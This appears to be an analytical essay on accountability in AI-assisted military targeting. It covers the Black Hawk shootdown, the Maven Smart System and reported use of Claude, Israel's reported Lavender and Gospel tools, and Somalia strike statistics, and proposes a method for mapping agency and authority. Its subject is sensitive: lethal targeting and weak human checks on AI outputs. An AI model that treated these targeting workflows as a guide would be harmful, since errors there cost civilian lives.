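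One of the seven agents was the *duty holder*, an officer whom the military holds personally accountable for risks to life. Britain introduced this role after a Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006 and a public review criticised how the military had managed the aircraft's safety. Before that, the organisation as a whole was responsible for such risks. The duty holder needs to hear from pilots about near misses, but the expert told the researchers that pilots vary in what they choose to report, so the duty holder may not know about some of the risks they are accountable for.

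The Navy raised the Hawk's minimum height to protect its pilots, but the aircraft simulates a missile less realistically when it flies higher, so the ship's crew gets worse training and faces more danger in a real attack. A review of the pilots' safety alone could easily have missed this effect. The analysis shows it because altitude is part of the information that links flying the aircraft to training the crew.

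The total of 137 deserves less weight because it counts table rows, each recording one piece of information that might not get through, and the researchers did not estimate how likely each failure was. Many of the remedies simply reverse the problem. For example, if pilots might not know the boundaries for flight operations, the remedy is to make the boundaries clear to them. The researchers also broke only one link at a time, and they acknowledge that no one can know whether such an analysis is complete.

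For AI tools, a link that works but carries false information is often worse than a missing one. If the classifier in the invented cell stops sending labels, the list stops changing and somebody will probably notice. If it labels a farm lorry as a missile launcher, all eight links keep working and every number in the table stays the same. Whoever maps the network can extend the technique by asking, for each link, what would happen if the information were wrong or late and who could tell. In this cell, only the human analyst could tell, and only by opening the original image.

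### The Black Hawk shootdown

According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq on 14 April 1994, killing 26 people. The fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone that protected Kurdish refugees. The weather was clear, and an AWACS radar plane was there to track the aircraft.

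*Fratricide* (Rafferty, Stanton and Walker, 2009) uses EAST to analyse what happened. The helicopters reported to the AWACS controller responsible for aircraft on their way to the zone, who marked them as friendly. They stayed on that controller's radio frequency and used the matching identification code even after entering the zone, where a second controller was in charge. They landed, took off again and reported their destination in a code the controller did not understand. Then they flew among mountains and faded from the radar. The AWACS crew assumed they had landed and removed their symbols from the screens.

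When the lead F-15 pilot reported a low-flying contact, the AWACS crew replied that they saw nothing there. The fighters' electronic identification check got no response. The pilot reported again, and this time the crew confirmed a contact but did not say whose it was. The F-15 pilots flew past to look and mistook the Black Hawks, which carried extra fuel tanks, for Iraqi Hind helicopters.

Rafferty and her co-authors divided the events into 11 phases and drew an information network for each. They found that the pilots knew a Black Hawk might fly that day. But a standing policy barred all other aircraft from the zone until the fighters had swept it, so the pilots expected no friendly aircraft there. When the AWACS crew had no new information for them, the pilots assumed that nothing had changed, and each later sign seemed to confirm it. The helicopters' mission was not among the key pieces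 of information in the network before they entered the zone.

The team members therefore had different and incompatible pictures of the situation. One controller had known about the helicopters, but the pilots who needed to know did not. Endsley could describe the failure in almost the same words. The National Interest's *Tragedy* traces part of the failure to the day's flying orders, which gave the controller no details of the helicopter flight to pass on. Aviation Safety Network's *Wikibase Occurrence # 77656* (2010) also cites the Air Force's failure to integrate Army helicopters into the wider air operation.

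The social network had 13 agents. Scores included repeated communications, so they could rise above 2. The air component's headquarters had by far the highest sociometric status (3.5), followed by the F-15 pilot who led the attack (1.917) and the controller who had marked the helicopters as friendly (1.75). The average was 1.09. By Stanton and Harvey's rule, only the headquarters would be a key agent, and the lead pilot would fall just below the threshold.

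These scores don't rank blame. A headquarters routinely sends orders to many people, so it would probably have scored high even if nothing had gone wrong. The Air Force court-martialled only one officer, the senior director on the AWACS, whose status of 0.917 was below average. US Deadly Events' *Two USAF F-15s Shoot down 2 USA Black Hawks, No. Iraq* lists a *New York Times* report of his acquittal in June 1995. The verdict doesn't prove that the map was right about him, because the court was deciding whether he had committed an offence, and a count of messages has little bearing on that.

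Omissions make the problem worse, because a person who had a duty to speak and stayed silent has fewer links and looks less important on the map. Nobody told the F-15 pilots that two Black Hawks were in the zone. A map of only the messages people sent gives that silence no weight in anyone's score. To show it, the researcher has to draw a second network of the messages that people's duties required and compare the two.

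The study has no such comparison, nor one with an uneventful patrol. It rated coordination at about 1.9 out of 3 and suggested that low coordination may have contributed to the shootdown, but without a score from an ordinary day, nobody can tell whether 1.9 is low. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, instead treated the accident as a lack of adequate control at each level of the organisation. According to a description of Snook's book on the case, *Friendly Fire*, almost two years of investigation with virtually unlimited resources had produced no culprit. Blame may have been spread too thinly for anyone to assign, or the investigators may have been looking for the wrong thing, and a network map can't show which.

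### Would two analysts draw the same map?

The numbers in a network depend on the observer's choices, even though they look objective. In Rafferty and colleagues' paper, one table gives 41 communications for the shootdown and another gives 161 transmissions. Both counts may be correct under their own definitions, but they would produce different scores.

Few researchers have tested how much this matters. Salmon and his co-authors, who helped to develop methods of this kind, concede in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* that the methods lack evidence of reliability and validity. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (2022) reports on whether people using three such methods, including broken links, got consistent results when they repeated an analysis, and whether the risks they predicted matched an independent standard.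 Consistency and accuracy were both weak to moderate, and no method did significantly better than the others.

That study measured whether analysts agree with themselves over time, not whether they agree with one another. Still, people who give different answers on different days are unlikely to agree closely with their colleagues. More encouragingly, Dallat, Salmon and Goode found in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* that a related method, Net-HARMS, achieved high validity when they pooled several participants' analyses. Pooling probably helps because different people overlook different risks, which is a good reason to have more than one analyst map a targeting cell.

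Small disagreements can also change the scores a lot. Suppose a second observer of the invented cell notices that the classifier not only sends labels to the ranking tool but also sends marked-up images directly to the human analyst. This adds one arrow to the map and raises the density only from 0.40 to 0.45. But information from the classifier can now reach the rest of the cell without passing through the ranking tool, whose betweenness falls from 3 to 0. The two observers would therefore disagree about whether the ranking tool is a bottleneck because of a single link. Anyone who publishes such a score should also report how it changes when they add or remove each link they were unsure about.

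## How AI tools are connected in a targeting cell

The invented five-member cell left out most of what a real targeting cell contains. A real cell follows a fixed cycle, passes standard documents between its sections and may draw on well over a hundred data sources. An investigator needs to know this usual arrangement before asking what an AI tool changed.

### The targeting cycle

The US Army divides targeting into four steps: decide, detect, deliver and assess. The commander and staff first decide which kinds of target, such as people, buildings or vehicles, matter most to the mission. They then look for those targets, attack the ones the commander approves, and find out what each attack did. The results affect the next round of decisions. The staff responsible for "fires", the military word for artillery, missiles and bombs, match weapons to targets.

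| Step | Main participants | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | The commander sets priorities with the intelligence, operations and fires staff, and a legal adviser explains the limits | A list of priority targets, guidance on attacking them, and a list of places that nobody may strike |
| Detect | Intelligence staff search for the targets and identify them | A target file with the location, the evidence and its date |
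| Deliver | Operations and fires staff prepare the strike, the legal adviser reviews it, and the commander approves or refuses | An estimate of civilian harm, the approval and the strike order |
| Assess | Assessment staff, often intelligence analysts, examine the result | A damage report, which may recommend another strike |

Information loses detail as it passes through these documents. The target file may hold months of evidence, while the strike order contains little more than a place, a time and a weapon. An aircraft crew could hardly use a longer order, but they have to trust that somebody read the file properly.

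Staff plan a strike on a *deliberate target*, such as a bridge, in advance because they already know it exists. A *dynamic target* is found too late for that process, so the cell may have only minutes, and the legal adviser may hear a spoken summary instead of reading a file. The likely errors also differ, because evidence on a deliberate target can be out of date by the day of the strike, while evidence on a dynamic target is usually recent but may be limited.

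Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, point out that armed forces could use decision-support systems at every step of this process. They also warn that calling these systems "support" assumes that they help their users. They add that people without privileged access can rarely identify exactly what part a system played in a particular attack.

### The Maven Smart System

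The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. Google withdrew the next year after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main industry partner. "Maven" now refers to the whole programme, including the models that recognise objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the software platform that combines the models' results with many other feeds. A Pentagon official said it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

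The most detailed public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, Maven took in data from 179 sources in 2024. These sources can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents.

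Computer-vision models search the images for objects and label them, and a yellow box appears around each potential target on the user's screen. The platform combines these detections with the other feeds on one map, and analysts can confirm or reject the labels. Once a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the strike. The user can compare these options by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the strike and watch the result, all without leaving the platform.

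*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes software that carries a request from intelligence analysts to the people who choose targets, then to the firing units, and finally back to analysts who examine the damage. The chain of command must still approve any request for a strike. The software covers most of the targeting cycle and holds the documents that separate offices used to pass to each other.

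Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. That was slow and risked copying errors, but it meant somebody had to look at each detection. Software that moves detections automatically avoids the copying errors but also removes the need to look. The analysts' validation could make up for this if they have time to do it well. CSIS asserts that the platform speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but it gives figures only for speed.

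The platform can also connect AI tools directly to one another. CSIS describes a March 2026 Palantir blog post in which another company's AI system detected objects, the platform imported the detections, and assistants running on a language model could answer questions about them. In a second example, an assistant received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. These were a vendor's demonstrations and may differ from what a working cell does, but they show a tool network in which a language model reasons about objects it did not detect itself.

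Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in the UK and Europe, told the BBC that a human always makes the ultimate decision and that the customer is responsible for the output, as quoted by theiceman in *Why won’t the Pentagon say if it’s using AI*. Mosley called this "the current set-up", which is a fair description because a customer could configure the software differently.

### What Claude did inside Maven

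Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, to classified networks. According to CSIS, language models let Maven's users ask questions in plain English and look for patterns in large amounts of material. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency that produced its vision models, told Manson that language models can identify patterns over time in thousands of detections. He also said they can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action.

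Accounts differ on whether Claude went further during the American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. In a passage quoted on the link blog skybrian, the Post referred to "Maven, powered by Claude" and cited two unnamed people. Klare (2026) likewise writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials credited Maven with identifying top-priority targets and helping to choose weapons.

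Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* describes Maven more cautiously, as designed to identify "military points of interest" and speed up analysis and targeting decisions. The Pentagon, Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. According to Defense One (2026), the chatbot Claude is one part of a larger system at Central Command, and the common picture of it choosing targets is mistaken.

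Some of the disagreement comes from loose wording. A point of interest becomes a target only when somebody nominates it, and journalists may not make that distinction. CSIS describes a ranking of weapons for a target the user has already selected, which is very different from a ranking of targets. The phrase "Maven, powered by Claude" leaves open whether the language model, a vision model or an ordinary sorting rule produced the order. The reports make it likely that Maven gave its users a prioritised list, but the evidence that Claude did the prioritising is weak.

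An accountability inquiry would need to know whether a tool only marked points of interest or also ranked targets. Staff still choose where to look first if the tool only marks points of interest, but a ranking affects which files they open at all, and a legal adviser may never see the fortieth entry. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) reported on 5 March that the Pentagon had still not explained exactly how it was using Claude.

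The Pentagon has reportedly since replaced the model. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Palantir's technology chief announced the replacement in October and said it had no operational impact. Anyone who now investigates a strike from the spring would therefore have to examine a model that the cells no longer run. One of Reuters' sources had expected Palantir to rebuild parts of its software too, so the prompts and workflows around the model may have changed.

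### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

Most of what outsiders know about the Israeli tools comes from journalists and their anonymous sources. The fullest account is by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six intelligence officers with experience of the war in Gaza and published his findings in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* in April 2024. He reports that the three tools do different jobs.

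| Tool | Reported input | Reported output | Next user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel | Intelligence on buildings and other structures | Recommended buildings to attack | An intelligence analyst |
| Lavender | Surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents | A score from 1 to 100 for how likely each person is to be a militant | An officer who checks the names above a threshold |
| Where's Daddy | The names of people already marked as targets, and data on their movements | An alert when one of them enters the family home | An officer who arranges the strike |

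Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army approved it for wide use about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. Officers then typically spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike. They mainly confirmed that the person was a man, so a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked would pass the check.

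The remaining tenth is the share of marked people in the sample who were not militants. If the same share held for the whole list of 37,000, it would amount to 3,700 people. Responsible Statecraft calls this a "10% false positive rate", but in statistics that term means the share of all non-militants whom the tool marks. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so if Lavender scored nearly all of them, a false positive rate of 10 per cent would have marked over 200,000 civilians, far more than the number of people on the list.

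That estimate may well be too low. According to Abraham's sources, the army sometimes lowered the threshold when it wanted more targets, and names with lower scores are more likely to be wrong. One source objected that the training data had counted some civil-defence workers as Hamas operatives. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have marked the same mistakes as correct.

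The Israeli military rejects much of this account. It told journalists that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and denied that the database was a list of people it could attack. It said its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the relevant definitions under international law and the military's directives. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

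The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. He described using machine learning to find unknown members of a militant group from the known ones, though he too stressed that people made the decisions. The military has been more open about Gospel. In November 2023 it wrote on its website that the system extracts intelligence quickly and gives a human researcher a recommendation, aiming for a complete match with the researcher's own identification. Researchers could also produce a complete match by simply agreeing with the machine.

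The military and Abraham's sources could be describing the same software. A database can hold a score for each person, and a rule can require an independent examination without setting how long it must last. The two sides disagree about the examination, and the best evidence would be a log of how long each officer had each file open and what the officer looked at.

### How a probability turns into a fact

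Lavender and Where's Daddy illustrate how any tool network can lose information about uncertainty when one tool's output becomes another's input. As Abraham's sources describe it, Lavender produces a score, which implies that it may be wrong. Someone sets a threshold, and everyone above it goes on a list. Where's Daddy takes the names on that list as given. Its alert that a person has come home need not show whether his score was 71 or 98.

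Suppose that a name is right 90 per cent of the time, as the sample suggested. Suppose also, to invent two more figures, that the phone the army is tracking still belongs to that person in 90 per cent of cases, and that he is still at home when the bomb lands in 80 per cent. If each figure holds regardless of the other two, the chance that all three are right is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.65

About one strike in three would then miss the militant it was meant for, although no step is wrong more than a fifth of the time. The last figure is invented, but it represents a real problem. Abraham's sources described long gaps between an alert and the bombing, and houses bombed after the target had left. The officer who receives the alert sees only the end result of the calculation. This loss of accuracy would occur even if nobody in the cell had automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite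 conflicting evidence.

Passing the score along with the label helps only if the classifier is *calibrated*, meaning that about 87 per cent of the items it scores at 0.87 turn out to be right. Many classifiers are not calibrated, and one that is can stop being so when conditions change. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that models tend to fail in settings unlike those they were trained on. Their example is a model trained to find flooded buildings in images of Houston, which might do badly in Germany. During exercises with Maven, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and the developers improved it. The soldiers could see the decline because they were comparing the output with real terrain, which a second tool that received only the labels could not have done.

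On a fused map, a detection that barely passed the threshold gets the same yellow box as a near-certain one, unless somebody designs the screen to show the score too. The box alone therefore doesn't expose a doubtful detection the way the large triangle on the *Palau*'s chart exposed a bad bearing.

A single detection by an AI tool can lead to a deadly strike, as it did in Syria in 2019. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, describes a vehicle that was on the road near Barisha while American special forces raided the nearby compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven's software detected the vehicle, which the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and severely injured a third, Barakat, who later told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm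 workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

As far as anyone has reported, the classifier correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not establish who was inside. Somebody must have judged the vehicle a threat, perhaps from its position and the danger to the troops, and the public account omits that judgment. It would therefore be wrong to list this strike as a classifier's mistake, since better detection would have found the same vehicle, possibly sooner.

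### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known figure on Maven's effects comes from Probasco's study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed its version of the platform in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco writes that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS quotes the comparison as the most striking public measure of the system's productivity. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) maps how such systems divide cognitive work between people and machines, and cites the comparison as evidence that AI redistributes that work. All three publications rely on the same comparison, so they are not independent evidence of Maven's effects.

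Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, quoting nobody by name, and attended one development exercise. They studied how the Army got the software built, and they did not define performance when making the comparison. They also compared an exercise, Scarlet Dragon, with a war. Units in Scarlet Dragon fire at practice targets, so they do not face return fire or have to find enemies hiding among civilians.

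The two headcounts may not cover the same work either. Hutchins would include in the newer cell whatever its results depend on. At least 21 software and AI companies took part in the development, and Probasco's interviewees suggested as many as 70. The companies' engineers do some of the work that the cell's staff no longer do. The saving in people may still be very large, but some of those who shaped a decision now work outside the cell, where people investigating the strike are less likely to look.

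A small staff also limits how much checking is possible. Army leaders hope the system will let firing units make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. If one commander also had to approve every decision, the commander would have 3.6 seconds for each. The rate is a goal, and most of the decisions might be easy dismissals, but at that rate a commander could not read even a short file on each one.

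### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, and The Intercept, an American news site, jointly published Shabibi's analysis on 18 November 2026. It is the main attempt to compare civilian harm before and after Maven's arrival. According to Manson, the military introduced Maven at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars compared the two years before that date with the two years after, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts.

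| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths rose by a factor of about 3.2, because the number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4 and deaths per strike by a factor of 1.3. Since much of the increase came from the larger number of strikes, the total alone is weak evidence of how careful each strike was. The increase in deaths per strike is also based on few events. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, so one or two especially deadly attacks in the first period would have changed the result.

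These figures don't show that Maven caused the increase. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted the stricter rules of the Obama years (The Intercept, 2019). Under the old rules, commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Looser rules would probably lead to more strikes and more deaths per strike, with or without AI. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

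The totals also don't settle whether Maven reduced harm. Shabibi finds no evidence that it did, and the totals show no reduction, but even more people might have died under the looser rules without it. A stronger study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes, under the same rules, that didn't. Researchers could make a rougher comparison between the nine months from the rule change to Maven's arrival and the months that followed, but one of those periods would include very few strikes.

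The counts are uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces operate in Somalia, so researchers risk attributing another country's strike to the United States. The US military could make the opposite mistake. In February 2020 its Africa Command acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia, while Airwars estimated between 71 and 139 since 2007, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). The new study's minimum is 104 for only four of those years, so Airwars must have added deaths to its records or changed how it counts them since 2020.

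It is also unclear how well Maven worked in Somalia. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. But the developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, so the models may have done better there.

In response to questions from Airwars and The Intercept, Palantir said that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. It did not address the Somalia figures in the remarks that Bot Mutiny quotes, and the article contains no reply from the Pentagon.

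Researchers would need a list of the strikes in which the military used Maven, and the military may not have one. In February 2024, American aircraft hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026), an investigation of his death by The Independent and Airwars, reports that Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been used in these strikes.

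## How agency and authority are mapped across people and tools

In a targeting cell, software can determine which vehicles people look at, but it has no right to approve a strike on any of them. A useful map of the cell records agency and authority separately, because a participant can have a great deal of one and none of the other. *Agency* here means only the capacity to change the evidence, options or time that the next participant has. It doesn't require a mind, so a ranking tool has agency if it can move a lorry from fortieth place to first. *Authority* is the recognised right to approve, stop or change an action, and it comes from laws, orders and appointments.

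Pfaff's monograph *Fighting with Data* appears to be the most direct published application of distributed cognition to AI-enabled targeting. Pfaff maps the targeting process twice, once without AI tools and once with them. He is a retired US Army colonel with a doctorate in philosophy, and he directs the Army War College Press, which published the monograph after peer review.

### Pfaff's two maps

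Pfaff calls his drawings cognitive maps. He starts from early work by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who in 1976 drew a person's beliefs as points joined by arrows, each showing that the person thought one thing increased or reduced another. Pfaff extends the method from one person's thinking to a whole staff. The Army's targeting manual lists 26 roles, and he keeps seven: the commander, the intelligence, operations and plans officers, the fire support coordinator, the legal adviser and a group that assesses results. In his maps, arrows show the direction of influence or dependency, and loops carry the results of later tasks back to earlier ones.

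He also connects each part of the process to one of the three levels of situation awareness in Endsley's account. In his example of the older process, a forward observer sees muzzle flashes and reports them, which is perception. The intelligence officer directs other sensors to the area, and the staff conclude that an enemy artillery battery is firing from a particular place, which is comprehension. The commander expects the battery to hinder friendly movement, which is projection, and orders a strike. Further observations confirm or contradict the original conclusion.

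Pfaff uses organisation theory to distinguish three ways in which the participants depend on one another. In *pooled* interdependence, they contribute separately to a common product, as when specialists in intercepted signals, images and human sources each add to one estimate. In *sequential* interdependence, one participant needs another's output before starting, as when a strike depends on an earlier detection. In *reciprocal* interdependence, each participant depends on the other. For example, supply units must deliver munitions before the guns can fire repeatedly, and the firing determines what the supply units have to deliver next.

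AI tools can turn pooled interdependence among people into sequential dependence on a tool. Suppose three intelligence sections used to bring their findings to a meeting, where a good intercept might cast doubt on a poor image. If a platform now fuses the three feeds before anybody sees them, the analyst depends on its single output, and the sections no longer debate their findings at the meeting. This conclusion uses Pfaff's categories, though he doesn't draw it himself.

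The table arranges his account of the two processes by level of awareness.

| Level | Older process | AI-enabled process |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | People review sensor data by hand, often in separate sections | Software reviews the feeds, classifies objects and flags anything unusual |
| Comprehension | Sections compare findings in briefings and recall similar cases | Software matches signals and may suggest explanations, which the staff test |
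| Projection | The staff estimate what the enemy will do from experience and doctrine | Software may offer predictions and courses of action, which the staff and commander judge |
| Decision to strike | The commander, or someone with delegated authority | The commander, or someone with delegated authority |

The bottom row stays the same, although almost everything the commander relies on changes. Pfaff's opening example shows how this might work. A model flags a group of armoured vehicles in a valley because they are too far apart for a defensive position and too irregular for an attack. Soldiers suspect a feint, or that the vehicles are protecting a valuable asset nearby. They adjust the model to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation, and the model automatically compares the formation with earlier reports. The soldiers still interpret the formation,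 but they are examining it because the model flagged it.

He uses John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles and mysteries to describe who should do what. A puzzle, such as a vehicle's type, has a right answer that more data can help find. A mystery, such as the enemy's intention, may stay unresolved however much data the staff collect, and commanders remain responsible for judging it.

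Pfaff's division of work between people and software is unclear about prioritising. He lists it among the things that people do, but elsewhere he includes prioritising engagements among the routine tasks that software automates. Both can be true if the commander decides that missile launchers matter most and the software ranks the individual launchers. But in the older process, a working group chaired by the fire support coordinator, with a legal adviser involved, produced the list of priority targets. An investigator would need to know whether anyone still discusses the order of individual targets once software produces it.

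Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, is generally sceptical of such divisions of labour. Since at least the 1970s, engineers have listed what people and machines each do best, and she reports the objection that these lists treat both sets of strengths as fixed. Giving a task to a machine can also create new weaknesses, such as the well-documented difficulty people have in staying vigilant. If she is right, the staff in the right-hand column of the table may be worse at testing explanations than those in the left-hand column, because they no longer assemble the evidence themselves. Pfaff also warns that operators may lose sight of how the software reached its conclusions.

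He calls his map simplified. He also calls his older process an intentional straw man, because the Army has already adopted much newer technology, so the contrast between the maps exaggerates what AI tools changed in any actual headquarters. He watched the 18th Airborne Corps experiment with AI-enabled targeting over four years, but he builds the older map from the Army's manual and earlier research, not from recordings of a staff at work. Both maps are therefore best read as an analysis of how the process works in principle. They can't show, for instance, how often a real staff questions the software.

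Like the links in a network map, Pfaff's arrows don't show authority. An order from the commander to the intelligence officer looks the same as a report going the other way. Pfaff explains in the text, however, that the commander keeps ultimate authority over an engagement and may delegate it.

### A procedure that records both

The procedure below combines Hutchins's tracing of representational states, the links and broken links of EAST, and Pfaff's comparison of a cell with and without AI tools. It adds a separate record of authority. Nobody has tested the combination on a working cell.

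1. Choose one decision, such as the approval of a particular strike, and trace the information behind it back to its sources. List every person and tool that changed the information, with the version of each tool.
2. For each of these nodes, compare what it received with what it passed on. The comparison shows what the node added, excluded, ranked or delayed.
3. Find out what else the node could have done, including whether it could have stopped the process. Settings and trial runs can show this for a tool, while for a person the researcher has to watch and ask.
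4. Record who received the output and what they could still do about it.
5. Look in orders, regulations and contracts for the person who had the right to approve, stop or change the action at that point, and for anyone who could overrule that person. Then check whether anybody has ever used these rights.

A good practical reason for putting agency and authority in separate columns is that the evidence for them comes from different places. An investigator may need a log to find out that an officer had a file open for 20 seconds, and a regulation to find out whether the officer was entitled to approve the strike.

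The invented cell has a classifier, a ranking tool, an analyst, a legal adviser and a commander. In one shift, the classifier sends 300 labelled vehicles to the ranking tool, which shows the analyst the top 40. The analyst has time to open 25 and forwards 6, and the commander approves 4.

| Node | What it receives | Agency | Whom it affects | Authority | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
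| Ranking tool | 300 labels with scores and locations | Ranks the vehicles and hides all but 40; can delay the whole cell by running slowly, or stop it by failing | The analyst directly, and everyone who relies on the analyst | None | The analyst, for the 40 on the screen; whoever controls the settings, for the rest |
| Analyst | 40 ranked vehicles and the original images | Adds evidence, rejects vehicles, leaves some unopened and chooses what to pass on | The legal adviser and the commander | May correct a label or reject a candidate, but may not approve a strike | A senior intelligence officer or the commander |
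| Commander | 6 files and the legal adviser's opinion | Approves or refuses, delays by asking for more evidence, and sets priorities that affect the next ranking | The strike crew, the people at the target and the rest of the cell | May approve, refuse or stop a strike within the law and standing orders | A higher commander |

Of the 300 vehicles, 296 did not become targets of an approved strike. The ranking tool hid 260 of them, the analyst left 15 unopened and rejected 19, and the commander refused 2. The tool has no authority but accounts for about 88 per cent of the exclusions, while the commander, who alone may approve a strike, accounts for less than 1 per cent.

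These percentages help show where nobody is checking, but they don't measure importance. Most of the 260 vehicles may be tractors that any analyst would have rejected immediately, while the commander's two refusals may have saved lives. The analyst can correct the ranking but sees only 40 of the 300 vehicles, and so can't correct the placement of the rest. Someone would have to review a random sample of the hidden 260 to learn what the tool leaves out.

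The 15 unopened files are difficult to assign to one row. The analyst left them unopened, but the tool had put them at the bottom of the list, and a different order would have left a different 15 unopened. Bode argues that agency in such cases arises from the interaction between people and technologies, not from either alone. That seems right about these files, so the researcher should record them under both nodes. Recording them under only one would suggest either a lazy analyst or an all-powerful tool, and the shift might have involved neither.

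The number of excluded vehicles is also an incomplete measure of agency, which depends on evidence and time as well as options. If the analyst forwards a file on a depot but leaves out a report that a family lives next door, the commander has the same options and authority but worse evidence. If the tool produces the list ten minutes late and the aircraft has fuel for only five more minutes over the area, the commander may have excellent evidence and can still refuse, but has no time to ask the analyst a question.

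### People who act before the shift begins

The three rows don't show why the tool lists 40 vehicles and not 60. Somebody chose that number, perhaps a year earlier and in another country. If the analyst has one hour for the list, 40 vehicles allow 90 seconds each, and 60 would allow one minute. The person who chose the number had seen none of the images from the shift, but still limited how carefully the analyst could look at each vehicle.

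According to Bode, the debate about AI in weapons at first focused on the last stage of targeting, when someone uses force. People "in the loop" must authorise an attack, while people "on the loop" supervise and may have a short time to veto it. She argues that a person at the end of the process can provide only the appearance of control, and that focusing on that person draws attention away from earlier work such as preparing data. She favours considering the whole life of a system, from research and testing through use and later evaluation to reuse or retirement. This is one reason she prefers to discuss human agency, which she understands as the capacity to make choices and act, rather than human control.

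Her approach adds several people to the map. Someone who labels training images may mark farm lorries as military vehicles, and the classifier may then repeat the mistake on every shift for years. The labeller has no authority over any strike and probably never hears of one. People who write doctrine influence the cell by defining which kinds of object count as targets and how much evidence an identification requires. These writers don't approve any particular attack, though their rules may bind a commander.

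Thresholds need special attention because it can be unclear who has authority to change them. A regulation might allow only a senior officer to set the classifier's minimum score, or the software might let any user with the right password change it. If the researcher finds a technician changing the threshold and no document that allows it, the two columns do not match, and the mismatch is worth reporting even if no strike has gone wrong.

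*Integrators* work between the people who build a tool and the people who use it, fitting it into an organisation's existing systems and procedures. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) argue in *Integrators at war* that research and public debate often neglect integrators in favour of developers and users, and that integrators remain invisible as long as they do their job well. They can be project managers, lawyers, systems engineers or specialists in interface design. They have to explain military needs to developers who may know little about war, and technical limits to users who may know little about AI.

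Müller and colleagues illustrate what can happen without trained integrators. Senior American officials used the messaging app Signal to discuss an upcoming military operation in Yemen and accidentally included a journalist. One official's phone had stored the wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion. The encryption worked, and nobody hacked the app. Müller and colleagues have no doubt that trained integrators would have noticed the danger. That is easier to believe in hindsight, but the example shows that a sound tool can fail because of how people connected it to everything else.

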